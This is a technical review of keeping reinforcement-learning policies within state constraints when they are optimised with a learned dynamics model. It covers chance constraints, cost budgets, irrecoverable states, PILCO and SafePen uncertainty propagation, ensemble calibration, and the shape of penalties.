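# Keeping to State Constraints When Optimising a Policy with a Learned Model

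## The problem and the ways to state a constraint on states

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. An agent (the learning program) observes the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is the policy. One run from a starting state to a last step is an episode, and training changes the policy so that episodes earn more reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also fits a learned model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and it mainly uses those predictions to improve the policy.

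Some states are bad enough that a designer wants to forbid them, such as a robot slamming into the objects around it, a car driving on the wrong side of the road, or a patient's blood glucose spiking. A state constraint requires the system to stay inside a given set of states, called the safe set, and a violation is a visit to any state outside it. An agent without a model usually has to commit some violations before it can learn to avoid them. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, say the main reason for using a model is that it lets the agent anticipate violations. But its predictions are only as good as the model, which is learned from limited data.

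### The loop, and where it can fail

Most of the methods share one loop. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) describe a simple version, called PILCO, in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*. The algorithm first applies random control signals to the real system and records what happens. It then fits the model to all the data so far. To improve the policy, it uses the model to predict the whole episode under the current policy, scores the prediction, adjusts the policy's parameters, and repeats these steps until the score stops improving. It then runs the new policy on the real system, adds the new recordings to the data, and repeats the process from the fitting step until the policy can do the task.

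PILCO predicts probability distributions over states. Many later methods instead use rollouts, which are sequences of states generated by repeatedly applying the policy to the learned model. Each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so errors accumulate as the rollout gets longer. For this reason, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, kept rollouts short and started them from states the real system had visited. Thomas and colleagues based their safe algorithm on this method.

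In *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017) simulated two cars approaching a junction, with the agent controlling only the first. The state consists of each car's velocity and its position relative to the crossing. The action is a force of up to 2,000 newtons that accelerates or brakes the first car. A state is forbidden if both cars are within 10 metres of the crossing. The reward depends only on the first car's position and peaks at a point past the junction, so a policy that maximises it can enter a forbidden state.

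On a plot of one car's position against the other's, the forbidden states form a square around the origin, 20 metres on a side. A safe trajectory must go around this square, so the first car must either cross early or wait. A trajectory between these two options enters the square and the cars collide, but the reward does not account for collisions.

The optimiser can return an unsafe policy even when the model's predictions are correct. Suppose the model correctly predicts that accelerating hard gives a 30% chance of both cars being in the square at the same time. An optimiser that maximises only reward may well still return that policy. Adding a term for predicted safety to the objective helps but does not guarantee safety because, as Polymenakos and colleagues point out, an unsafe policy can still be the optimum if its expected reward is high enough.

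It can also fail because of the model. If every recorded run was slow, the model has to extrapolate how the car brakes at higher speeds, and it may predict a stop metres short of the crossing when the real car would end up in it. Deisenroth and colleagues show that a handful of data points fits many possible models, so an algorithm that picks one and follows it beyond the data makes predictions that are essentially arbitrary but fully confident. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how safety estimates can then be overconfident in regions that are unsafe.

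Optimisation makes this worse because the optimiser selects policies with good predictions, including those whose predictions are good only because the model is wrong. Janner and colleagues warn that policy optimisation can exploit model errors in this way, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) finds that exploitability is inevitable when the class of policies is sufficiently rich. That result uses a yes-or-no definition of exploitation, so it does not measure how much damage to expect.

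The two failures need different remedies. A perfect model would not stop an objective from trading safety for reward, and a heavier penalty on predicted violations has no effect where the model predicts none. Both remedies also assume that someone specified the constraint correctly. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term specification error for a hazard that is missing from the reward, cost or constraint. For example, none of the four state variables represents a pedestrian at the junction, so no improvement to the loop would keep the car away from her.

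### Every state, a whole trajectory, or an average

In a noisy system, "keep the cars out of the square" can mean several different requirements. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, which draw on three ideas.

The strictest constraint requires every state to be safe. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, write this as h(x_t) ≤ 0 for all times t, where h is a function that is positive on the forbidden states. At the junction, h could be 10 metres minus the farther car's distance from the crossing. They treat deterministic systems, where this requirement can be taken literally. If the state has Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, a policy has some chance, however small, of violating the constraint at every step.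 The designer then has to settle for a probability of safety, such as 99% at each step.

A chance constraint sets a minimum probability that the whole trajectory is safe. It requires P(s_1, …, s_T all in the safe set) ≥ 1 − δ, where T is the number of steps and δ is the tolerated risk. Polymenakos and colleagues use this form, typically with δ = 10%, and estimate the probability from the model's step-by-step predictions.

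A cost budget limits an average instead. Each state or action carries a cost, and the expected total over an episode must not exceed a fixed number. A decision problem with a reward and a budget of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process, the standard formulation in the field. If forbidden states cost 1 and all others cost nothing, the total is simply the number of violating steps. (Wachi and colleagues list this special case under the name "state constraint", which is confusing, since it tolerates violations as long as the average stays low.)

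The probability of staying safe at each step can be much higher than the probability of staying safe for a whole trajectory. Polymenakos and colleagues used episodes of 25 steps for a simulated swimming robot. If a system has a 99% chance of staying safe at each step of such an episode, given that it has been safe until then, its chance of staying safe throughout is 0.99 to the power 25, or about 78%, so more than one episode in five contains a violation. A 90% chance per trajectory requires about 99.6% per step. The gap is wider for longer episodes. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), a humanoid robot makes 50 decisions a second for ten seconds. Over those 500 steps, 99% per step leaves less than a 1% chance of a trajectory without a violation.

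This calculation assumes that 99% is the probability of being safe at a step given that the episode has been safe until then. If 99% is instead the share of all episodes that are safe at each step, we can conclude only that between 75% and 99% of trajectories have no violations. The share is 99% if all the violations fall in the same 1% of episodes, and 75% if no episode has more than one violation.

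A cost budget can guarantee a chance constraint. Every episode with a violation contains at least one violating step, so the share of such episodes cannot exceed the average number of violating steps per episode. An average of 0.1 therefore means that at most 10% of episodes contain a violation. Wachi and colleagues prove this by adding up the per-step probabilities (Boole's inequality) and class the budget as a conservative approximation of the chance constraint. It can be very conservative. For example, a policy that enters the square in 4% of episodes and stays there for five steps each time satisfies the 10% chance constraint, but it averages 0.2 violating steps per episode, which is twice the budget.

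A looser budget guarantees much less. An average of one violating step per episode allows a policy that violates once in every episode. It also allows one that is safe in 24 episodes out of 25 and spends the whole of the other in the forbidden set. Zhang and colleagues object to cost budgets because the total can stay under the limit while individual steps violate the constraint. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) makes the corresponding point about safety averaged over time. A policy with a 90% probability of keeping the whole trajectory safe is safe in more than 90% of steps on average, but the reverse does not hold. To guarantee that probability over 25 steps, the designer has to raise the required average from 90% to 99.6%.

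The route also depends on the average being undiscounted, which is easy to overlook. Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so late violations count for less. Mestres and colleagues derive how much this weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a budget designed for 10% risk gives a bound of about 11.3% over 25 steps, which is a minor increase. Over 500 steps, a violation at the last step counts for less than a hundredth of one at the first, and the bound is near 300%, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A smaller budget restores the guarantee but makes the policy more cautious.

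Designers often mean a chance constraint, but a cost budget is easier for an optimiser to use. Mestres and colleagues tried optimising under the chance constraint directly and found that it tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse, with only one yes or no per episode. They instead trained with a discounted cumulative cost, smoothed so that it also discourages states near the boundary.

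### Irrecoverable states

To stay out of the forbidden set, a policy must also avoid irrecoverable states, which are allowed but from which every sequence of actions leads to a violation. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time, even if it brakes at once. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) describes a car heading towards a kerb at 80 km/h. A collision is inevitable from one metre away, but there are many ways to avoid it from one kilometre away.

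In the junction example, suppose the second car has stalled on the crossing and the first approaches at 20 metres per second. If the first car weighs 1,000 kilograms, the full braking force of 2,000 newtons slows it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 100 metres to stop. The forbidden states begin 10 metres from the crossing, so at this speed the irrecoverable states begin 110 metres from it. The stopping distance would fall to 25 metres at half the speed, or rise to 200 metres at the original speed with twice the mass.

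The designer could draw the square without knowing the car's mass, its brakes or how the other driver behaves. She would need to know these dynamics to draw the irrecoverable region, but the agent is there to learn them. Thomas and colleagues therefore assume a list of forbidden states but no list of irrecoverable ones. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) states formally that the forbidden set, which the designer specifies in advance, and the dynamics together determine the irrecoverable set uniquely. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls the existence of irrecoverable states a major challenge for safe reinforcement learning. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) assume that even the forbidden states are often unknown beforehand, and their agent learns from the costs it observes.

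With a learned model, the agent can estimate the irrecoverable region, but errors in the model shift the region's estimated boundary. If the model overestimates braking force by a quarter, it predicts a stopping distance of 80 metres when the real car needs 100. Over the 20 metres between those distances, the model predicts a safe stop that the car cannot make.

The prediction also has to reach far enough ahead. Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation follows within some fixed number of steps after the system enters an irrecoverable state. For the car, the stopping time sets this limit, which is ten seconds in the case above. A shorter rollout can end while the car is still outside the square but can no longer avoid entering it. Chance constraints and cost budgets over a fixed episode have the same weakness, because an episode that ends one step before the crash counts as safe.

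Noise makes it harder to separate recoverable states from irrecoverable ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls a state viable if some policy can avoid failure from there forever with probability one. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) requires only that some policy stay safe for a finite number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ, because unbounded noise makes it impossible to guarantee safety forever. If a state fails this weaker test, every policy starting there has a probability above δ of failing within those steps, though failure need not be certain.

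### The final policy and the policies on the way

We must also decide which policies have to be safe, because the loop produces a series of them and runs each one on the real system. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) distinguishes two requirements. The first is that the policy at the end of training keeps its expected cost within the budget. The second applies the same limit to the policy in every episode, including the earliest, when the model is least accurate. A training violation is a violation that occurs in the real environment while the agent is still learning. Such violations do no harm when the agent trains entirely in a simulator, where only the final policy matters, but each one may break the robot when the agent learns on a physical one.

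Under a cost budget, at least, guarantees for the final policy are much more common than guarantees for training. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn under such a budget while interacting with the environment, and only one has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training. Of the eight they list that require every step to stay within a fixed limit with certainty, seven have one. Even a training guarantee may not rule out every violation. The one Vignola and colleagues prove concerns expected cost, and *Towards Safe World Models* cautions against reading a theorem about expectations or chance constraints as a guarantee of zero violations on every trajectory.

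Risk also adds up over training. Polymenakos and colleagues allowed up to 15 runs on the simulated system in each of their junction experiments. If every policy carries the permitted 10% risk and the runs are independent, the chance of completing all 15 without a collision is about 21%. To keep the total risk over 15 runs to 10%, each run would need about a 99.3% chance of being safe.

The first run poses a problem because there is no model yet to make predictions. PILCO and the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues both start with random controls. For the swimming robot, Polymenakos and colleagues collected ten episodes with a random policy and left them out of the count of violations. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms that all start the same way, but on a real machine violations in those episodes would matter as much as any others. Vignola and colleagues argue that safe exploration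 is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify any policy as safe if the dynamics could be anything. They therefore assume a prior model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that keeps within the budget, with some room to spare, under all the dynamics the prior allows. Eisele and colleagues require only some initial data from the environment and a definition of failure, so they aim to minimise failures during training without promising that there will be none.

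## Predicting whether a policy will break the constraint

A chance constraint applies to a whole trajectory, but most learned models predict only one step. PILCO predicts the whole trajectory by feeding each predicted distribution into the next prediction until the end of the episode. The estimated risk of a violation comes from these distributions, so it is only as accurate as they are.

### From one step to a whole trajectory

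PILCO's learned model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Given the recorded data, it returns a normal distribution for the output at any input. At the junction, the input would be the positions and velocities of the two cars plus the force on the first car. Deisenroth and colleagues fit one Gaussian process to each state variable, and together these processes predict the change Δ_t = x_{t+1} − x_t instead of the new state.

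The predictions depend on a measure of similarity between inputs, the kernel k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (x − x′)). It is largest when the two inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate that Λ controls. For a new input, the model's prediction has

- mean k_*ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ y
- variance k_** − k_*ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k_*

Here y contains the recorded changes and K the kernel values between the recorded inputs. The vector k_* contains the kernel values between the new input and the recorded ones, k_** is the kernel value of the new input with itself, and σ_w² is the noise variance. The second term of the variance is how much the data reduce the initial uncertainty. Far from all the data, this term vanishes, leaving the variance at its maximum, and the predicted mean change is zero. A model trained without data from fast cars therefore wrongly predicts that a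 fast car will stand still, but with a wide margin of uncertainty.

From a known state, one prediction is simply a normal distribution. The difficulty begins at the second step, where the input is itself uncertain. At each step, PILCO does the following:

1. It starts from a Gaussian distribution over the current state, with mean μ_t and covariance Σ_t.
2. It passes this distribution through the policy and obtains a joint Gaussian over states and actions.
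3. It averages the Gaussian process over all those possible inputs. The result is not Gaussian and has no convenient formula, but its mean and covariance do. PILCO computes these two exactly and replaces the result with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. This replacement is called moment matching.
4. It adds the predicted change to the state, so that μ_{t+1} = μ_t + μ_Δ and Σ_{t+1} = Σ_t + Σ_Δ + cov(x_t, Δ_t) + cov(Δ_t, x_t). The new Gaussian is the starting point for the next step.

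The variance of the change, Σ_Δ, comes from the model's uncertainty about the dynamics and from different starting states leading to different changes. Deisenroth and colleagues also tried approximating the model's mean by a straight line around the most likely input. This ran five to ten times faster than moment matching but tended to underestimate the variance. On a simulated task of swinging up a pole attached to a cart, it succeeded in about 83% of test runs, compared with about 95% for moment matching. In another test on this task, the success rate fell from 94.5% to zero when they discarded the model's uncertainty and kept only its mean.

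A single Gaussian describes the predicted trajectories poorly when they split into groups. Suppose half of them cross the junction before the second car and half after it. A Gaussian fitted to both groups puts much of its mass between them, where the cars collide, so the predicted risk is too high. Deisenroth and colleagues saw such a split early in training on a double pendulum. PILCO then learned a controller that kept the trajectories in one group, because a wide distribution around the target has a higher expected cost.

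### The probability of a safe trajectory

Polymenakos and colleagues built their algorithm, SafePen, on these predictions. Let q_t be the share of the predicted Gaussian at step t that lies inside the safe set S:

q_t = ∫_S N(x; μ_t, Σ_t) dx

SafePen approximates the probability that the whole trajectory is safe by the product of these shares:

Q ≈ q_1 × q_2 × … × q_T

It includes Q in the objective, with a weight that it adjusts during training, and also uses Q to decide whether a policy may run on the real system.

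To improve a policy, the optimiser needs the gradient of Q with respect to the policy's parameters θ. By the product rule, this is the sum over steps of dq_t/dθ times all the other q's. If the constraint is an upper limit b on one variable, then q_t = Φ((b − μ_t)/σ_t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its derivatives with respect to μ_t and σ_t have standard formulas. Polymenakos and colleagues note that rectangular constraints, such as the square at the junction, are also easy to differentiate. The moments μ_t and σ_t are differentiable functions of θ and the moments one step earlier, so applying the chain rule back to the start of the episode gives dq_t/dθ.

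The alternative is to sample trajectories and count the safe ones. For a fixed set of random draws, most small changes to the policy leave that count unchanged and a few make it jump, so it gives a gradient method little information. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs*, a 2016 extension of PILCO, states that moment matching gives smoother gradients and fewer local optima than sampling methods. But the moment-matching formulas restrict the choice of policy. *SafePILCO* (Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues, 2020), a software version of the algorithm, requires a policy for which the state and action can be jointly Gaussian. It provides linear policies and policies that are sums of bell-shaped curves called radial basis functions.

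The product of the per-step probabilities treats the steps as independent, so it can greatly underestimate the chance of staying safe when errors are correlated. Suppose the predicted position has mean 8 and standard deviation 1 at every step, and the limit is 10. The limit is two standard deviations above the mean, so each step is safe with probability 97.7%, and the product over ten steps is 79%. But if the errors are fully correlated, a trajectory that is one unit above the mean at the first step is one unit above it at all ten. Every trajectory is therefore either safe throughout or unsafe throughout, and the true probability of staying safe is 97.7%.

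The product is a cautious estimate when being safe at one step makes safety at the other steps more likely. For Gaussian states and a single upper limit, it never exceeds the true probability if no two steps are negatively correlated. Positive correlation is common. For example, if a car's brakes are weaker than the model predicts, the car will be too far forward at every later step. Negative correlation can arise in a system that oscillates, because an overshoot in one direction is followed by an overshoot in the other.

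Even then, the product overestimates the probability of staying safe only slightly when the risk is small. Adding up the per-step risks, as before, shows that the ten steps above are all safe with probability at least 77%, whatever the correlations. A product of 90% implies a true probability of at least 89.4%. A chance constraint that SafePen enforces through the product is therefore nearly as strict as stated, provided that the Gaussian at each step is right.

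SafePen's estimates roughly matched what happened in simulation. With a tolerated risk of 10%, Polymenakos and colleagues recorded 30 collisions in 526 runs at the junction, or 5.7%. On the swimming robot, one episode in ten on average violated the joint-angle limits, exactly the tolerated rate. Averages like these can still include policies whose risk the model badly underestimated.

### When the predicted spread is too small

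The spread can be too small partly because PILCO treats uncertainty about the model as if it were independent noise at each step. Suppose the agent does not know exactly how strong the brakes are. Their strength is fixed, so the errors this causes in the car's predicted speed have the same sign at every step, and their sum grows in proportion to the number of steps. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. After 20 steps of braking, the total error is 20 times the one-step error if the errors share a fixed cause, but only about 4.5 times if they are independent.

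*The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) identifies the term missing from the formula for Σ_{t+1}. The formula accounts for the effect of the current state on the predicted change, but omits the covariance that arises because the same unknown function also produced the current state. Its example is a system that follows dx/dt = −ax + B, where B is an unknown constant with variance β. The state settles at B/a, so the variance of the prediction should approach β/a². With time steps of length h, the standard calculation instead approaches β/a² multiplied by ah/(2 − ah). For a = 1 and h = 0.1, this is about 5% of the correct variance, and a shorter time step makes the underestimate worse.

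Ridderbusch and colleagues conclude that earlier work using moment matching has probably underestimated uncertainty, by an amount that depends on the time step. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a survey, likewise warns that neglecting these correlations can severely degrade the uncertainty estimate. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2019) proposes both a sampling method and a modified linear approximation that keep the correlation. However, sampling from a Gaussian process takes a lot of computation, which for the most accurate method grows with the cube of the number of function values.

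Correlation thus has two opposite effects on SafePen's estimate. Multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were independent usually makes Q too low, while propagating the uncertainty as if it were independent makes the standard deviations too small and Q too high. The two errors may offset each other, but they may not. In the example above, suppose the true standard deviation is 3 instead of 1. Each step is then safe with a probability of only 75%. The whole trajectory is safe with a probability of at most 75%, so the product of 79% is too high.

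Moment matching can also fail on its own, because it approximates the state distribution as a Gaussian at every step. Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, constructed a one-dimensional system to show this. If the state x is between −1 and 1, the next state is x⁴ with the sign of x, so the state shrinks rapidly towards zero. Outside this interval, the state doesn't change. They fitted a Gaussian process to data from the system and compared moment matching's predictions with 100 trajectories sampled from the fitted model.

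With a small initial variance, nearly all the trajectories converged to zero and the prediction was adequate. As the initial variance increased from 0.1 to 0.6, more trajectories started outside the interval and stayed there, but the predicted variance still fell almost to zero. When the starting distribution is centred on zero with variance 0.6, about 20% of the starting states lie outside the interval, and these alone keep the true variance above 0.38 forever.

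The prediction goes wrong even though moment matching computes the mean and variance of a single step exactly. After one step, the true distribution has a sharp peak near zero and two separate groups beyond ±1. The matched Gaussian lacks these groups and places some of their probability between −1 and 1. The next step moves the states in that interval towards zero, the next Gaussian moves more probability inside, and the process repeats. If a constraint required the final state to lie between −1 and 1, the predicted risk after enough steps would be close to zero, yet one trajectory in five would violate the constraint.

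Deisenroth and colleagues describe moment matching as typically conservative, while Polymenakos and colleagues wrote in 2019 that methods using these Gaussian approximations tend to underestimate uncertainty. Both can be right about different systems. At the junction, the Gaussian overestimates the risk because it puts probability in a dangerous gap between two safe groups. In the system above, it moves probability from a dangerous group to a region where the dynamics make it disappear.

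### A bound on the model's trajectories

The 2019 paper replaces the approximation with a bound. It starts from any sequence of single predicted states x̂_0, x̂_1, and so on, such as the means from moment matching. Around each one, it draws a box of size K_t that is meant to contain the model's actual state x_t. Let e_t be the distance between x_t and x̂_t. The bound on the next error is

P(e_{t+1} > K_{t+1}) ≤ P(sup |x̂_{t+1} − f(x, u_t)| > K_{t+1}) × P(e_t ≤ K_t) + P(e_t > K_t)

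where f is the random function described by the Gaussian process, u_t is the action, and the supremum runs over all states x in the current box.

The state can end up outside the next box in two ways. It may already be outside the current box, in which case the bound assumes it will be outside the next one too. Or it may be inside the current box and the dynamics carry it out. In that case, the bound uses the highest probability of ending up outside the next box from any point in the current one, even a point where the state is unlikely to be. The bound does not require the state to be Gaussian, so it still holds when trajectories split into groups. The recursion starts from the known distribution of the initial state.

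To use the bound, the designer picks a tolerance ε, and the algorithm searches for the smallest boxes that keep P(e_t > K_t) below ε. The state then lies inside its box with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. If all the boxes lie inside the safe set, the policy is safe at each step with at least that probability. Polymenakos and colleagues propose using this test as SafePen's check. As stated, the guarantee applies to each step separately, so a designer who wants a 90% probability of staying safe over all five steps of a five-step run could set ε to 2%, which keeps the sum of the risks to at most 10%.

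They tested the bound on the mountain-car task, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They fitted the model to 500 random actions, computed 90% bounds for a sequence of five actions, and drew 1,000 trajectories from the real simulator. Of these, 91.6% stayed within the bounds. However, the bounds widened quickly, with the margin on velocity rising from 0.02 to 0.595 over the sequence. By then it exceeded every velocity the model had predicted.

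In a second test, they computed bounds for feedback controllers on five small systems with linear or quadratic dynamics. At a tolerance of 10%, between 3.5% and 9.6% of the transitions violated the bounds. The bound also worked on the system where moment matching failed, and its boxes widened as more trajectories stayed outside the unit interval.

The bound applies to the model's trajectories, not to those of the real system. The proof assumes that the real dynamics are a sample from the fitted Gaussian process, and Polymenakos and colleagues leave error in the model to future work. Their tests did use trajectories from the real systems, but these systems were simple and the models had hundreds of data points. A violation rate of 9.6% against a tolerance of 10% leaves little room for a worse model.

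The other limit is the amount of computation required. To find the extremes of the mean and variance within a box, the algorithm repeatedly divides the box into smaller ones, and in the worst case the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The test systems had at most three state variables, while the swimming robot has eight and a building-temperature task on which Polymenakos and colleagues tested SafePen has seven.

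### Ensembles and compounding error

Gaussian processes also need more computation as data accumulate. The computation for a moment-matching step grows with the square of the number of data points, and Deisenroth and colleagues switched to an approximation after only 300 points. Later methods therefore often use neural networks, which can learn more complex dynamics from more data. A single network of the simplest kind gives only a point prediction, so these methods train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ.

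For M networks with predictions f_1, …, f_M, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the mean μ(s, a) as the prediction and the average squared distance from it as the uncertainty:

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version of the ensemble, in which each network trains on a different random resample of the data and predicts a Gaussian. The width of each Gaussian represents noise in the system, which more data cannot remove, while disagreement between the networks represents a lack of data. Where data are plentiful, the networks have to agree in order to fit them, but elsewhere their predictions can differ. The method cannot detect an error that all the networks share, because such an error produces no disagreement.

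An algorithm can estimate risk from an ensemble by simulating many rollouts and counting how many violate the constraint. This avoids both of SafePen's approximations, because it does not multiply probabilities across steps or assume the states follow a Gaussian distribution. If each rollout uses the same network throughout, an error in that network persists, as an error about the brakes would. The common method instead picks a network at random at every step, which treats uncertainty about the model as noise that varies from step to step.

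Frauenknecht and colleagues report in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this method substantially overestimates the randomness of the real system, because the random choice of network adds variation that the environment does not have. This is compatible with the finding that treating model uncertainty as noise makes the predicted variance too small, since the two results compare the predictions with different things. Frauenknecht and colleagues compare them with the real system, which has only one set of brakes, so uncertainty about the brakes' strength adds spread that the system itself would not show. Ridderbusch and colleagues compare them with how widely the predictions should spread given what the agent does not know, which is the relevant comparison when setting a safety margin.

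Errors accumulate however the rollouts choose their networks, and the dynamics amplify or dampen those already present. If every step multiplies the existing error by 1.1 and then adds an error of size ε, the total is about 16ε after ten steps and 98ε after 25. If the factor is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10ε. This is consistent with *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022), which found that the system's dynamics are the strongest factor in the size and shape of long-term prediction error.

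Training a model on multi-step rollouts can reduce its error over long predictions. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the Robotic World Model, a neural-network simulator of a four-legged robot, and trained it in two ways. One version learned to predict a single step from recorded states, and the other learned from rollouts that continued from its own predictions. On ten held-out episodes, the one-step version had 5.9 times the error of the other after 368 steps, and it did worse on every episode. It was slightly better at predicting one step ahead in a test on short recordings. A low one-step error is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict a violation several seconds away.

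Several methods stop a rollout when the model becomes too uncertain, instead of keeping every rollout short, which can miss later violations. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) removes the fixed limit on length and ends a rollout when the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold based on its uncertainties on the training data. Infoprop, described by Frauenknecht and colleagues, stops a rollout when disagreement at the current state is too high or when small errors have accumulated too much along the way. Researchers used it to train a one-wheeled robot to race with 11 minutes of real-world data, and the resulting policy beat a conventional controller.

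Stopping a rollout early protects the optimiser from bad data, but it does not show that the policy is safe, because a violation might have occurred had the rollout continued. Eisele and colleagues, whose safety filter uses Infoprop, therefore count entry into an uncertain region as a failure.

### How well ensembles are calibrated

Uncertainty estimates can be used to decide when to stop rollouts if they show where the model is less reliable. To support a claim such as "the risk is below 10%", they must also be the right size. A model is calibrated if its predicted range of next states contains the true next state as often as it should. If the errors are Gaussian, a range of one standard deviation either side of the mean should contain the true next state about 68% of the time, and a range of two standard deviations about 95%.

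Singh tested whether ensemble disagreement ranks prediction errors correctly and whether it matches their size, using the trained model released by the developers of an ensemble version of the Robotic World Model. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over rollouts of 100 steps, but greatly underestimated their size. The true value should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time, but it did so only 16% of the time at one step and 4.6% at 100 steps. To correct this, the standard deviation would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step and 31 times larger at 100.

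In the earlier example with mean 8, standard deviation 1 and limit 10, the model's predicted risk for a single step is 2.3%. If the true standard deviation is 6.6, the actual risk is about 38%.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), which covers the same model, gives three reasons:

- Even one step ahead, where no error has accumulated, the squared error is 174 times what the disagreement implies.
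- The five networks share most of their structure. For each of them, 89% of the parameters are identical to those of the others, so they can disagree only about what the shared part passes on. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps but still far too confident.
- At each step, the released code gives every network the average of all five predictions as its next input. This pulls the networks back together, so their disagreement cannot grow with the accumulated error. When each network continued from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

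The last two are design choices that developers can change. The first is harder to fix, because separately trained networks can make the same mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) gives a clear example from outside reinforcement learning. Ten networks, trained separately to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash, were accurate on average and agreed closely. But because they shared a bias, ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 42% of the time. In one of the five test crashes, they did so only 5% of the time.

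The predicted noise can be wrong as well. Each network in the Robotic World Model predicts a standard deviation, but Singh found that the training procedure pushes it towards zero. The procedure draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. The expected penalty is (μ − y)² + σ², which is smallest at σ = 0 however noisy the system is. A loss based on the likelihood of the data avoids this, and it recovered the correct noise level in a test where that level was known.

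These results are for particular models, and the main one concerns a single robot, gait and dataset. Ensembles can do better, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that their coverage on new data has been good in some examples, though rarely as good as that of Gaussian processes.

When the shortfall in the uncertainties grows with the length of the rollout, one rescaling factor is not enough. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. For the released model, this brought the share of true values within one standard deviation close to the 68% target. At 100 steps, however, 16% of the true values still fell more than two standard deviations from the prediction, instead of 5%. Large errors were more common than under a Gaussian, and they matter most for a constraint because a cautious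 policy violates it only when something unusual happens. For models tested on episodes they had not seen, the rescaling gave adequate coverage in only 72 of 180 cases.

Singh measured all this on recorded data and did not train a policy. Coverage may be even lower on the states that an optimised policy visits, because optimisation can exploit model errors.

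## Fixed penalties and how large they must be

The simplest way to use a predicted violation is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward and then optimise as usual. Deisenroth, Rasmussen and Fox (2011) did this in *Learning to Control a Low-Cost Manipulator using Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, using PILCO on a $370 plastic robot arm that had to stack foam blocks. The arm had no sensors, so a depth camera tracked the block in its gripper. The block started below the top of the tower, so a straight path to the target would have hit the tower.

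The cost included a penalty for each block already in the tower. The penalty was a bell-shaped function of position, exp(−½ (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)), which equals 1 at the block's centre m and falls with distance at a rate that S controls. PILCO can average such a function exactly over a predicted Gaussian, so the optimiser gets a gradient even when the arm's predicted position is uncertain. Every penalty had a weight of 1, the same as the highest reward for being at the target.

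They trained a separate controller for each of five blocks and repeated the training four times, with ten runs on the real arm each time. The arm hit the tower in 75 of 200 training runs without penalties and in 7 with them. In tests after training, penalties raised the share of blocks placed successfully from 42% to 89%, because controllers trained without them often clipped the top block. Penalties also delayed the first improvements by one or two runs. They discouraged collisions but did not rule them out, which raises the question of what shape and size of penalty would do so.

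### The shape of the penalty

Suppose a car earns 1 unit of reward for each metre it drives past a limit, up to 5 metres. Let d be its distance past the limit.

A constant penalty p applies to any violation, however small. The car can gain at most 5, so it stops at the limit if p is above 5 and drives the full 5 metres if p is below 5. A linear penalty w·d also has a threshold. Each extra metre adds 1 to the reward and w to the penalty, so the car stops at the limit if w is above 1 and drives the full distance if w is below 1.

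A quadratic penalty has no such threshold. The car maximises d − ½wd², which is largest at d = 1/w. With w = 10 it stops 10 centimetres past the limit, and with w = 100 it stops 1 centimetre past it. The violation disappears only as w goes to infinity. The penalty's slope is zero at the limit, so a small enough step across it always adds less penalty than reward. The linear penalty's slope, by contrast, jumps from 0 to w at the limit.

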